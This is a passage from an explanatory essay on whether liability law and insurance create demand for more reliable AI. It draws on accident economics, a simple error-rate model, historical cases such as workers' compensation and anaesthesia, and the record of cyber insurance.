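# Liability and insurance as sources of demand for more reliable AI

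## Who pays for an AI system to make fewer errors than its customers demand

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Insurance is a contract under which somebody else pays, for a fee. Both can affect how often artificial intelligence (AI) systems make mistakes, because both can change what a mistake costs a business that could have prevented it. That business may be a developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which trains an AI model and sells access to it. Or it may be a deployer, which uses a developer's model in its own work or product, such as a law firm that drafts briefs with it or an airline that runs a customer-service chatbot on it. When the brief cites a court decision that never existed, or the chatbot promises a refund the airline does not offer, the one who loses money is often not the developer.

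Most AI failures are ordinary errors, mistakes in normal use that nobody tried to cause. Developers can spend money to make them rarer by training a model for longer, testing it harder or letting it spend more time on each answer. Customers will pay for this until a further improvement is worth less to them than the extra price or wait. The error rate at that point is the market level of reliability. People disagree about whether courts and insurers push error rates below it, and whether they also reduce tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large losses. The gravest of these risks is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon. Preventing it depends on adversarial reliability (how well a system holds up against someone who searches for inputs that make it fail), which a low rate of ordinary error does not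 guarantee.

### Why customers stop paying

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT give some indication of how much reliability customers demand. In January 2026 the company cut the time that one of its reasoning models spent on an answer, at two of the available settings, because users preferred faster responses, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. It cut the time at the standard setting again in February. Shortly before these cuts, it had stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to slower, more capable models, though subscribers on more expensive plans kept this routing. Those models could take minutes to reply, and a source blamed them for a fall in daily use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

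This is better evidence about patience than about willingness to pay for accuracy. OpenAI also had its own motive, since the routing had raised the share of free users on reasoning models, which cost more to run, from under 1% to 7%. At the other end of the market, OpenAI was already selling a slower model, o3-pro, in 2025 for questions "where reliability matters more than speed", and tested whether it could answer the same question correctly four times out of four. The market therefore has no single level of reliability that customers will pay for, and someone checking a date for a quiz will stop paying at a very different point from a bank reconciling its accounts.

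*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI. But people who report this worry may still choose a faster answer over a more reliable one. The paper's own tests of 15 models found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which the paper defines as, among other things, getting the same result on repeated runs and failing in predictable ways. The paper contrasts AI with aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The regulator did not set that target by asking passengers how much more they would pay for their tickets.

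How quickly buyers lose interest in further quality is uncertain. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) model a developer whose potential buyers each pay only if the model reaches a certain quality. They initially assume that doubling quality halves the number of new buyers gained from each further unit of quality. But what developers actually spend on training would maximise profit only if that number fell by about 15% with each doubling. Either demand for better models is greater than ChatGPT's free users suggest, or developers are spending too much. The result applies only loosely to error rates, because quality here means how well a model predicts text.

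### When the market gets it wrong

The economics of accidents explains why anyone might want more reliability than customers choose to buy. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates this with a product that costs 10 to make. Made carelessly, the product has a 9% chance of causing a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 9. Making it carefully costs 2 more but lowers the chance to 3% and the expected loss to 3. Care is worth taking because it reduces the expected loss by 6, which is more than it costs.

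If buyers bear the loss and can see the risk, the careless product costs them 19 (a price of 10 plus an expected loss of 9) and the careful one 15, so the careless seller goes out of business even without legal liability. If buyers cannot tell one seller's product from another's, no seller will spend the extra 2 on care, because no buyer will reward it. The same happens when buyers can see the risk but the loss falls on people who are neither the seller nor the customer, which economists and lawyers call third-party harm.

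Shavell expects commercial customers to know the risks better than households do, because they buy repeatedly and in large quantities, and calculate before they buy. Much AI is sold to such customers, which suggests that the market will reduce many ordinary errors on its own. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes this view of hallucinations, the fabricated statements that language models present as fact. Hallucinations slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, so a developer that eliminated them would win business from its rivals. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects no such reward for reducing tail risks, which are too rare and uncertain for customers to notice the reduction.

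### What a legal claim adds

Courts can make an error expensive in several ways. A sanction penalizes a lawyer or litigant for breaking court rules, for instance by filing invented citations. Under negligence, a business pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than the law required, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Product liability, the responsibility of makers and sellers for defective products, is called "strict" in the United States, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces how it has drifted back towards negligence in complaints about a product's design or warnings. Contract liability is the duty to pay for breaking an agreement, though the agreement may cap the sum. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), companies that sell AI legal services frequently include such caps in their terms.

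In Shavell's example, both negligence and strict liability lead the seller to spend 2 on care. Under negligence, a careful seller owes nothing to victims and can charge 12. Under strict liability, it must also recover expected payouts of 3, so it charges 15. If competition leaves the seller no profit to cover these costs, customers pay for the extra care and, under strict liability, the compensation too, even when only strangers benefit.

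Neither rule eliminates accidents. In another of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and lowers the expected loss from 15 to 10, while high care costs a further 3 and lowers it only to 8. A firm that must pay for every accident will stop at moderate care, which also minimizes social cost as Shavell measures it.

### A simple model of the choice

The same reasoning applies to an error rate. Let a firm choose e, the share of uses in which its system goes wrong. Reliability costs k/e, where k is a constant that stands for how expensive accuracy is, so that halving the error rate doubles the bill. The system has Q uses a year. Each error loses the firm v in custom and has a chance q of leading to a payout of L, which makes the expected payout qL per error. The firm picks the e that makes this total smallest:

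k/e + Q·e·(v + qL)

Fewer errors raise the left-hand term and shrink the right-hand one. The total is lowest where the last bit of improvement costs exactly what it saves, at k/e² = Q(v + qL). Solving for e gives

e* = √(k / (Q(v + qL)))

Without liability, qL is zero and the formula gives the market level, √(k/(Qv)). If v is $1 and qL is $8, liability raises the firm's cost per error from $1 to $9, and the error rate falls to √(1/9), or one third, of the market level.

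In an invented example where k is $100,000 and the system is used a billion times a year, the market level is 1%. The firm spends $10 million on reliability and loses $10 million in business from 10 million errors. When liability adds $8 to the cost of each error, the firm triples its spending on reliability to $30 million and the error rate falls to about 0.33%. The system still makes about 3.3 million errors a year, which cost the firm $30 million in lost business and payouts, but preventing more of them would cost more than it saved.

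The error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost of an error, so cutting errors to a tenth of the market level takes a hundredfold increase in that cost. Cutting them to a thousandth takes a millionfold increase, which here means an average of about $1 million per error, including errors that nobody notices or sues over. Liability will therefore produce near-zero error rates only if payouts are very large or the cost of reducing errors rises much more slowly than k/e as the error rate e falls.

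The curve is an assumption, chosen because it is easy to solve. If each halving of the error rate cost the same fixed sum, the $8 would bring errors down to a ninth of the market level. If costs rose with the square of 1/e, errors would fall only to about half. The constant k can also change. A technical advance that made reliability a hundred times cheaper would cut the error rate tenfold without any lawsuit, so there is reason to be cautious about crediting the law with improvements that come after it.

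Adding v to qL hides two complications. A customer who receives a payout has less reason to leave, so v may fall as qL rises; the sum is most accurate when the victims are not customers. The payout also has to affect the firm that chooses e. If a court fines a deployer for an error in a developer's model, the developer is affected only if the deployer demands a better model, switches to another developer, or has a contract that makes the developer reimburse it.

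### What an insurer changes

A business that fears such payouts can buy insurance. It pays a premium, a fee agreed in advance, and the insurer takes on the losses that the policy covers. The policyholder still pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Trout gives the example of a technology company that has a limit of $5 million per claim and faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach. The insurer owes $5 million for the whole breach, not for each lawsuit. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover.

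Insurance can undo the reduction in errors that liability achieved. The cause is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because an insurer will pay for the loss. In the model, if the insurer covers every payout for a flat premium, the firm pays the same amount whatever its error rate. The $8 no longer affects its decisions, and errors return to the market level. If a deductible leaves the firm bearing $3 of the $8, errors settle at half the market level. A premium that rises and falls with the error rate restores the full incentive, because the firm pays for each expected error in advance.

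Much depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its client is. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that an insurer can cheaply verify a safety device but may have no way to tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. An AI system's error rate looks measurable in principle, at least for tasks where someone can check the answers. *Operational Agency* (2026) accordingly predicts that AI insurers will eventually tie premiums to specific safety practices, as cyber insurers did after an early period of broad, expensive policies.

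### Why disasters are different

Everything so far assumes that the firm can pay. A person or company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Any liability beyond those assets does not deter it. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

For a disaster with yearly probability p and harm H, a firm with assets A that it can lose faces an expected cost of

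p·min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two sums. Take a probability of 1 in 10,000, a harm of $1 trillion and assets of $20 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. The firm faces $2 million of it.

The gap can lead a firm to reject precautions that are worth taking. For example, a precaution that halved the probability of harm would be worth $50 million a year to society but would save the firm only $1 million under strict liability, so the firm would not pay more than that for it. Negligence does slightly better, as Shavell showed in general terms, because a firm that takes the required care escapes liability entirely. Here the firm would pay up to $2 million, which is still only a twenty-fifth of what the precaution is worth to society.

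Such a firm would also not choose to insure itself fully, because at a fair price, 98% of the premium for $1 trillion of cover would pay for losses that the firm would not bear if it were uninsured. Shavell (2005) examined two remedies: requiring people to hold a minimum level of assets before they take up a dangerous activity, and requiring them to buy insurance. Compulsory insurance works only up to the amount that insurers will sell, and Trout puts the maximum for a single company at around $20 billion. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

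The result of the worked example is very sensitive to the $20 billion figure, which was chosen for convenience. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. If its owners regard all of that as at stake, they face about $85 million of the $100 million. Victims might recover far less than the owners lose. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reported capital spending of only $46 million in a quarter, which suggests that little of the company's value lies in equipment a court could sell. But deterrence depends on what the owners stand to lose, and for the richest developers that may now be most of a trillion-dollar harm. Trout, writing when these companies were worth much less, doubted that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem. He guessed that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave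 much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident. He gave more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence.

Even so, a firm cannot lose more than its assets. Once a harm is large enough to ruin the firm, a harm ten times larger would not increase the firm's loss.

### What "consumer expectations" means

The phrase "consumer expectations" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the market, it means what buyers demand and will pay for. In product liability law, the consumer-expectations test treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The two can differ, since a buyer may knowingly choose a cheap system that errs often, and a bystander whom it injures may still have a claim. But the public may also grow so used to chatbots making things up that a court following the test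 would expect no more of them than the market already does.

Those with the most faith in courts and insurers think that sanctions, product claims and insurance terms make people willing to pay for error rates close to zero, far below the rate at which customers stop caring about improvement. Sceptics reply that liability and insurance mostly shift losses from one party to another, through contractual caps, exclusions and premiums that depend little on how careful anyone has been. Others think liability and insurance could help prevent catastrophes only if the law changed in the way *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) proposes, with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that nearly became disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

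## The case that courts and insurers create demand for near-zero error rates

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case a decade before AI chatbots were common. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), they argued that private insurers often regulate dangerous behaviour better than governments do. Part of their reasoning, in the shorter version published by the Cato Institute, is that insurers have better information and more reason to use it. A court learns only what the two sides present, and the parties often settle first. A government agency inspects a small sample of the conduct it regulates and does not pay for the harm if its rules fit badly, whereas an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk.

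In this account, courts create the liability that businesses insure against, and insurers turn a vague legal duty into specific instructions. Negligence law requires drivers to take due care, for example, while insurers' claims staff presume that a driver who runs into the back of another car was at fault. Trout cites estimates that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to people with a legal claim for an injury. Many businesses therefore experience the law mainly through their insurance premiums and the conditions of their policies.

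Several people have since applied the argument to AI, and some of them would profit if others accepted it. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and that to get it they must adopt the safeguards insurers require. Trout was then a consultant to AIUC, and the company did not fund the research for his own paper.

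Kevin Kalinich (2025), an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told a US Senate subcommittee that underwriting standards, the tests a customer must pass to get cover, "often act as a form of guardrails". He said underwriters offer broader terms to companies that can document strong controls, such as audit trails and procedures for validating a system. He conceded that insurers lack the loss data to price some AI risks, such as hallucinations, with confidence.

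Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes furthest. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), he calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, because many businesses cannot carry on an activity without insurance for it. His example is the 2012 sanctions on Iran, when the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports turn away ships without it. The cutoff stopped these tankers from carrying Iranian oil but did not make them safer. Allen thinks insurers are now using the same power over AI mostly to withdraw, when they could instead set conditions for covering it.

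None of these people promises error rates near zero. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect insurance to produce "a more efficient level of accidents", which still includes every accident that would cost more to prevent than the harm it causes. To push error rates close to zero, insurers would have to do more than pass on the expected cost of claims.

### From a premium to a lower error rate

An insurer has reason to want fewer accidents because, once a customer has paid the premium, it keeps whatever it does not pay out in claims. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, lower the premium and take customers from its rivals. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that volatile losses force insurers to hold more capital in reserve, which is expensive.

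Insurers first exert influence through the application form, where they ask how the customer manages a risk and make certain precautions a condition of cover. For AI, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* urges insurers to require adversarial testing, documentation of the model and a plan for responding to incidents. Checking every answer would cost too much, so insurers, according to Ben-Shahar and Logue, accept most answers as true, investigate closely only when someone makes a claim, and refuse to pay if they find that an important answer was false. A vendor that exaggerated its testing might discover only after a lawsuit that it had no cover.

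Insurers can also charge less to customers who reduce their risk. American car insurers often take 20% off the premium for theft cover if the owner fits Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Insurers also monitor customers after they sign. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to inspect how operators have built their landfill sites and to suggest changes. Trout expects such monitoring to be easier with AI than it was with nuclear power, because a tester can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. Finally, an insurer can turn a customer away, or join other insurers in paying for safety research that no single customer would fund.

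These tools affect different parts of the formula in the previous section. A premium that tracks the error rate makes the firm keep taking qL into account. Research and coaching make reliability cheaper, which lowers k. If customers insist on insured suppliers, and the insurer charges more for each error or cancels cover after too many, each error also costs the firm more in lost business, which raises v. Because the error rate depends on a square root, even large changes in any of these terms reduce it only moderately.

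A refusal to insure can have a much larger effect. Suppose the firm in the earlier example can get cover only if its error rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the market level. It would have to spend $100 million a year on reliability instead of $10 million, while the business it lost through errors would fall from $10 million to $1 million. Before paying the premium, it would be $81 million a year worse off. It would still comply if the customers who insist on cover brought in more than that in annual profit. To achieve the same error rate through payouts alone, courts would have to raise the firm's average cost per error from $1 to $100.

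Insurers' demands are the most plausible route to very low error rates, but this route depends on insurers refusing business that they could charge more for. If one insurer demands an error rate of 0.1%, another can accept 0.5% at a higher premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this choice as an advantage over government rules, since each policyholder buys only the precautions that are worth their price. But those policyholders will accept error rates well above zero. Negligence law adds another obstacle, because a client that has taken reasonable care should owe its victims nothing. Trout therefore thinks insurers are unlikely to offer discounts for care well above the legal standard.

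Whether customers insist on cover is also uncertain. Trout and his co-authors cite Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot assistant against copyright claims. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. Business customers can evidently get vendors to accept a legal risk. But a rich vendor can make such a promise and pay the occasional claim without changing its model, so the episode is weak evidence that demand for cover makes AI more reliable.

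Ben-Shahar and Logue favour making manufacturers strictly liable because a manufacturer's liability insurer studies its designs and quality controls, whereas health insurers rarely know which products their policyholders use. By the same reasoning, if law firms bear the cost of invented citations, their insurers will probably look at how lawyers check their briefs and learn little about how the developer trained the model.

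### Fire and cars

People who expect insurers to make AI more reliable cite fire insurance as their oldest example. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, an insurer owned by its policyholders. According to Trout and colleagues, it improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and that protection is worth more to an insurer that covers the whole street than to the owner who pays for the bricks. An insurer that covered many users of one AI model would have a similar reason to look for faults in that model.

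In 1896 American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model safety codes. The codes are not binding until a state or local government adopts them. Governments almost always do, and Allen gives insurers much of the credit because they grade each community on how strictly it enforces its code and set premiums accordingly. Insurers clearly changed how people built, but estimating how many fires they prevented would require comparing similar cities with and without their influence.

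Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90% over the 20th century, and Trout credits insurers with contributing to this. In 1959 insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and they later lobbied for compulsory airbags. But most of the decline cannot be the institute's work, because it had already happened by 1960. By the US government's count, deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960. They then fell to about 1.5 by 2000, while the federal government began to set safety standards for cars and states made people wear seat belts.

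The institute probably sped up some improvements. Trout cites a study by Brumbelow, which found that the institute's headlight ratings were correlated with how often cars crashed at night. Such ratings give car makers a reason to improve something that buyers would struggle to judge themselves. The airbag is harder to credit to insurance alone, because insurers were asking the government to require it.

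### Injuries at work

Around 1900, only about half the families of American workers killed on the job received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages, according to Aldrich, a historian of workplace safety. An employer could usually defeat a claim by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or that a colleague was to blame. Between 1911 and 1921, most states replaced this system with workers' compensation, under which employers paid fixed sums for injuries regardless of fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculated that in most states a worker's death now brought the family about two to eight years' earnings.

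Trout calls these laws remarkably successful. He writes that once employers were clearly liable, insurers' inspectors and safety engineers began working, and better technology and practices cut injury rates by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Aldrich's figures do not support this.

| Year | Manufacturing injuries per million hours worked | Compared with 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 24.2 | – |
| 1931 | 18.9 | 22% lower |
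| 1939 | 14.9 | 38% lower |
| 1945 | 18.6 | 23% lower |
| 1950 | 14.7 | 39% lower |
| 1960 | 12.0 | 50% lower |
| 1970 | 15.2 | 37% lower |

The injury rate in manufacturing fell by 38% between 1926 and 1939, but it rose during the war and by 1945 was only 23% below its 1926 level. It did not fall to half that level until 1960. The series begins after nearly all the states had passed their laws, so it is a poor test of the laws' effect. The steel industry's figures start earlier, and its injury rate fell by nearly three quarters between 1910–13 and the late 1930s.

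Aldrich thinks the higher cost of accidents started the long decline. Large companies suddenly took an interest in safety, put guards on machines and set up safety departments. But he also credits changes that had little to do with liability. Factories switched to electricity, which improved lighting and removed dangerous systems for transmitting power. Workers also changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were inexperienced. During the boom of the 1960s, manufacturing injuries rose by about a quarter, although employers were as liable as before.

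Fishback and Kantor report studies that found fewer fatal accidents in manufacturing under workers' compensation but more in coal mining. They suggest that accidents cost more to prevent in mines. American miners worked in separate underground rooms, where managers could hardly supervise them, and better compensation may have made some workers less careful. If so, making employers pay for accidents reduced deaths where employers could reduce the risk.

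The evidence is better that the way insurers set their prices affects safety. Small companies paid much the same premium whatever their accident record, and Aldrich concludes that the new laws had little effect on them. Large companies, whose premiums depended more on their own accidents, became safer. This matches what the model in the previous section predicts for flat and risk-based premiums, although large companies could also more easily afford safety engineers.

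Sources disagree about how much government regulation contributed to workplace safety. Silvestre (2011) found in *Improving Workplace Safety in the Ontario Manufacturing Industry, 1914–1939* that safety standards and factory inspections had failed to reduce accidents before workers' compensation gave employers a financial reason to invest in safety. A public board ran Ontario's scheme, so this is evidence for making employers pay but not for private insurers. In the United States, the Cato Institute, which wants to abolish the federal safety agency founded in 1970, attributes most protection at work to workers' compensation and the courts. Aldrich judges that federal regulation has, on balance, helped.

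### Anaesthesia

Malpractice claims had a more direct effect on anaesthesia. In the early 1980s Harvard's teaching hospitals, which jointly owned their insurer, were paying heavily for anaesthetic accidents. In many of these, nobody had noticed that the patient was no longer getting enough oxygen. In 1985 the hospitals' anaesthetists agreed on minimum standards for monitoring patients during surgery, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the following year. The society also began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims to study what had gone wrong.

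Anaesthesia became much safer, but the size of the improvement is disputed. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that deaths had fallen from about 1 in 5,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to 1 in 200,000 or fewer. In 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse reviewed the published figures and the records of two hospital networks, and put the rate nearer 1 in 13,000.

The pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood, came into wide use in the same years as the standards. In a trial published in 1993, Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have one or go without. Staff who had the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but their patients did not have measurably fewer complications or deaths. Deaths were already so rare that even a trial this large could have missed a benefit. Better drugs and training also improved survival, so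 nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the lawsuits. The lawsuits did give doctors a financial reason to act and a collection of cases they could use to decide where to start.

### The reply to moral hazard

The theory of moral hazard predicts that insurance makes people careless. If it does, insurers who make their customers safer may only be undoing harm that insurance caused. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia, who found strong evidence that drivers take more risks once they have insurance. But he also cites research on American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer under monitoring.

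Trout replies to the objection that the effect of insurance depends on how careful the policyholder would have been without it. If an uninsured firm already takes the right amount of care, an insurer cannot improve on that and may make things worse. If the firm takes too little, an insurer that monitors it and sets conditions may add more care than the coverage removes. Judgment-proof firms are the standard example of firms that take too little care. Trout cites Boomhower's research on oil and gas drilling, where compulsory insurance improved the record of companies that could otherwise have escaped their debts through bankruptcy.

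Trout believes that the leading AI developers also take too little care. He blames the race for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and the fact that rivals can copy safety research that a developer has paid for. If one developer caused a disaster like the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the public backlash would hurt the others too, but each would rather let the others pay for prevention. An insurer that covered several developers would have a reason to fund shared research and would not care which of them won the race.

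But this reply is weakest for ordinary errors, many of which Trout expects the market to reduce anyway. He notes that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, and he sees a much smaller role for insurers in preventing small product accidents than in preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders. On his theory, insurers can still help prevent small accidents by certifying products whose quality buyers cannot judge, or by paying for research that benefits the whole industry. Neither would necessarily bring error rates close to zero.

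Some ordinary errors do harm people who aren't using the AI. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, says it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 because Google's AI-generated search summaries wrongly told people that a state attorney general was suing it. The company sued Google for $110 million. People searching for an electrician have little reason to pay for more accurate statements about the firms they reject, so a court or an insurer could demand more reliability than Google's users do. Riedenstein argues that even if insurers refuse to cover such claims, companies would have a strong reason to develop clearer safety standards because they would have to pay the damages themselves.

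## The case that liability and insurance move losses without preventing them

People who doubt that lawsuits and premiums will make AI safer rely mainly on the history of cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data theft. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff predict that AI insurers will set premiums by a customer's size and industry, as most cyber insurers do. Such premiums may keep the insurer solvent, but customers don't pay less if they spend money on safety.

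*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) allows for exceptions, and accepts that insurers could collect good data on crashes of self-driving cars. For most risks from chatbots and AI agents (systems that act for a user, for instance by placing orders or moving money), it predicts that insurers will help customers owe less without making harm less likely.

Schwarcz had made a broader argument in 2022 with Kenneth Abraham, another professor of insurance law. They agree that insurers take steps against moral hazard, but they call these steps damage control because they mostly limit carelessness that the insurance itself created. To prevent losses, an insurer would have to make its customers safer than they would be without insurance. In the earlier model, even a premium that tracked errors perfectly only restored the error rate an uninsured firm would have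 chosen.

Trout answers that many firms take too little care even when uninsured. This answer depends on insurers being able to recognise and reward good precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff think two decades of cyber insurance show how hard that is.

### A market that grew out of lawsuits

Cyber insurance is a reasonable test because it also began with liability. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People learned of thefts they would otherwise not have heard about, and many sued. By 2015, according to a study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, breached companies were spending an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying victims. Companies bought insurance to cover such costs.

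In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, give discounts to customers that adopted them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, report that at least four million American firms had cyber policies by 2020, twice as many as in 2016. But Schwarcz and Wolff see little sign that insurance made those firms harder to attack.

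### What insurers did not know

Insurers price a risk using records of past losses, but they had few such records for cyber attacks. American companies seldom had to report incidents other than breaches of personal data, and most kept quiet about them to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. An insurer that does not know how much a precaution reduces losses cannot work out how large a discount to offer for it.

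Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied more than 180 sets of documents that insurers had filed with state regulators between 2007 and 2017. One insurer had used ten years of claims from fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage other people's money, to estimate how its cyber losses would grow. Another had analysed its main competitors' rates. Some charged small businesses a flat price. One of these insurers put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and the average loss at $49,800, for an expected annual loss of $99.60. It added a margin and charged $153, regardless of the customer's security.

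Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble. A car crash is hard to hide, but a company whose AI agent sent money to the wrong account may tell nobody. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never find out that AI was involved.

Cyber insurers also faced attackers who changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers. They doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals, most of whom worked in or around the British insurance market. One workshop participant said premiums had risen by roughly 100% in about a year, and an interviewee spoke of customers paying twice as much for half the cover.

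A discount for a particular precaution can go out of date, as the same criminals showed. Companies had protected themselves against ransomware by keeping better backups, so that they could restore their files without paying. From 2019, gangs began to steal the data before locking it and threaten to publish it. Good backups remained useful, but a company that had them might still pay to keep its data private.

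Careful companies sometimes could not get insurance because of other companies' losses. Insurers withdrew from whole industries, and a broker told Mott and colleagues that finding cover for new clients in those industries had been "nigh on impossible", even for those with the best security. A hospital or council in that position gains nothing from insurers by improving its defences.

Insurance may even have encouraged ransomware attacks. A member of one gang said that an insured victim was almost certain to pay, and *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that ransoms paid by insurers help to fund further attacks. The evidence is weak. In a survey cited by Mott and colleagues, 89% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of other organisations, but some of the victims may have bought it after the attack. The worry also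 applies only where somebody profits from causing the loss, which is not the case when a company's chatbot mistakenly promises a customer a refund.

### Why better security earned so little

Most insurers assess a customer's security with a questionnaire, and truthful answers can mislead them. A consultant told Mott and colleagues about a company that had installed intrusion-detection software on all its computers and reported this on the questionnaire, but had never switched the software from learning mode to blocking mode. Another company satisfied its insurer that it had a backup procedure, but had not made a backup for eighteen months.

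A proper inspection would have caught both faults. One interviewee thought that even a reasonable security assessment would cost at least £15,000, and that most organisations paid little more than that for the policy. Schwarcz and Wolff add that customers and brokers resist intrusive checks, so an insurer that insists on them risks losing business to one that does not.

Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, compared 68 cyber insurance application forms with three established security standards. They found that insurers asked too little about how companies govern their security, respond to an attack and recover from it. The forms date from 2016 to 2023, so some were written before ransomware losses led insurers to demand more.

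Insurers had little reliable information about a customer's security, so they relied on facts they could check, such as its size and industry. In one price list that Romanosky and colleagues found, companies with up to $100 million in assets had a base premium of $5,000, while those with $75 billion to $100 billion had a base premium of $45,000. The insurer could then multiply the premium by a factor for the customer's industry, such as 0.85 for accountants or 1.20 for hospitals and universities.

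Some insurers did reward security. One in California multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if the customer had an information security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if it had no such policy. For a premium of $20,000 before this adjustment, the difference could be as much as $8,000 a year. That gave customers a good reason to write a policy and schedule yearly reviews, but the insurer could not tell from its questions whether staff followed the policy.

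These price lists are old and cover businesses, but more recent evidence on individuals is similar. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods examined 50 home and cyber policies in the United States and Britain and found no evidence of discounts for precautions such as antivirus software.

Even an insurer that could inspect every customer would need to know which security measures to look for. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, found that no authority collects the evidence and ranks measures by how well they work. Their review of existing studies ranked reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers first, followed by installing software updates promptly. Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition, which sells cyber insurance.

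The insurance broker Marsh McLennan tried to measure how well particular precautions worked. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched the broker's records of cyber incidents with hundreds of questionnaires in which companies had described their own security. Announcing the results in 2023, the broker reported that companies which automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Three other measures that insurers had required more often were less effective, according to Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report*.

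One of the three was multi-factor authentication, which asks users for proof of identity besides a password. Cybersecurity Dive reported that companies that used it everywhere it mattered, including for remote access and administrators' accounts, were 1.4 times less likely to suffer damage from an attack. That is a reduction of a little under 30%. Companies that used it only in some places got no such benefit, although they could truthfully tell an insurer that they had it.

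The study does not prove that either measure caused the difference, because a company that configures its servers well probably does other things well too, and the companies assessed themselves. But if the ranking is even roughly right, insurers spent years requiring the wrong measures.

### Lower liability, same harm

The sceptics' most serious objection is that insurers can reduce claims more cheaply than by preventing accidents. In the formula, an insurer can lower its costs by making errors rarer or by reducing q, the chance that an error leads to a payout, and it can reduce q by hiring good lawyers.

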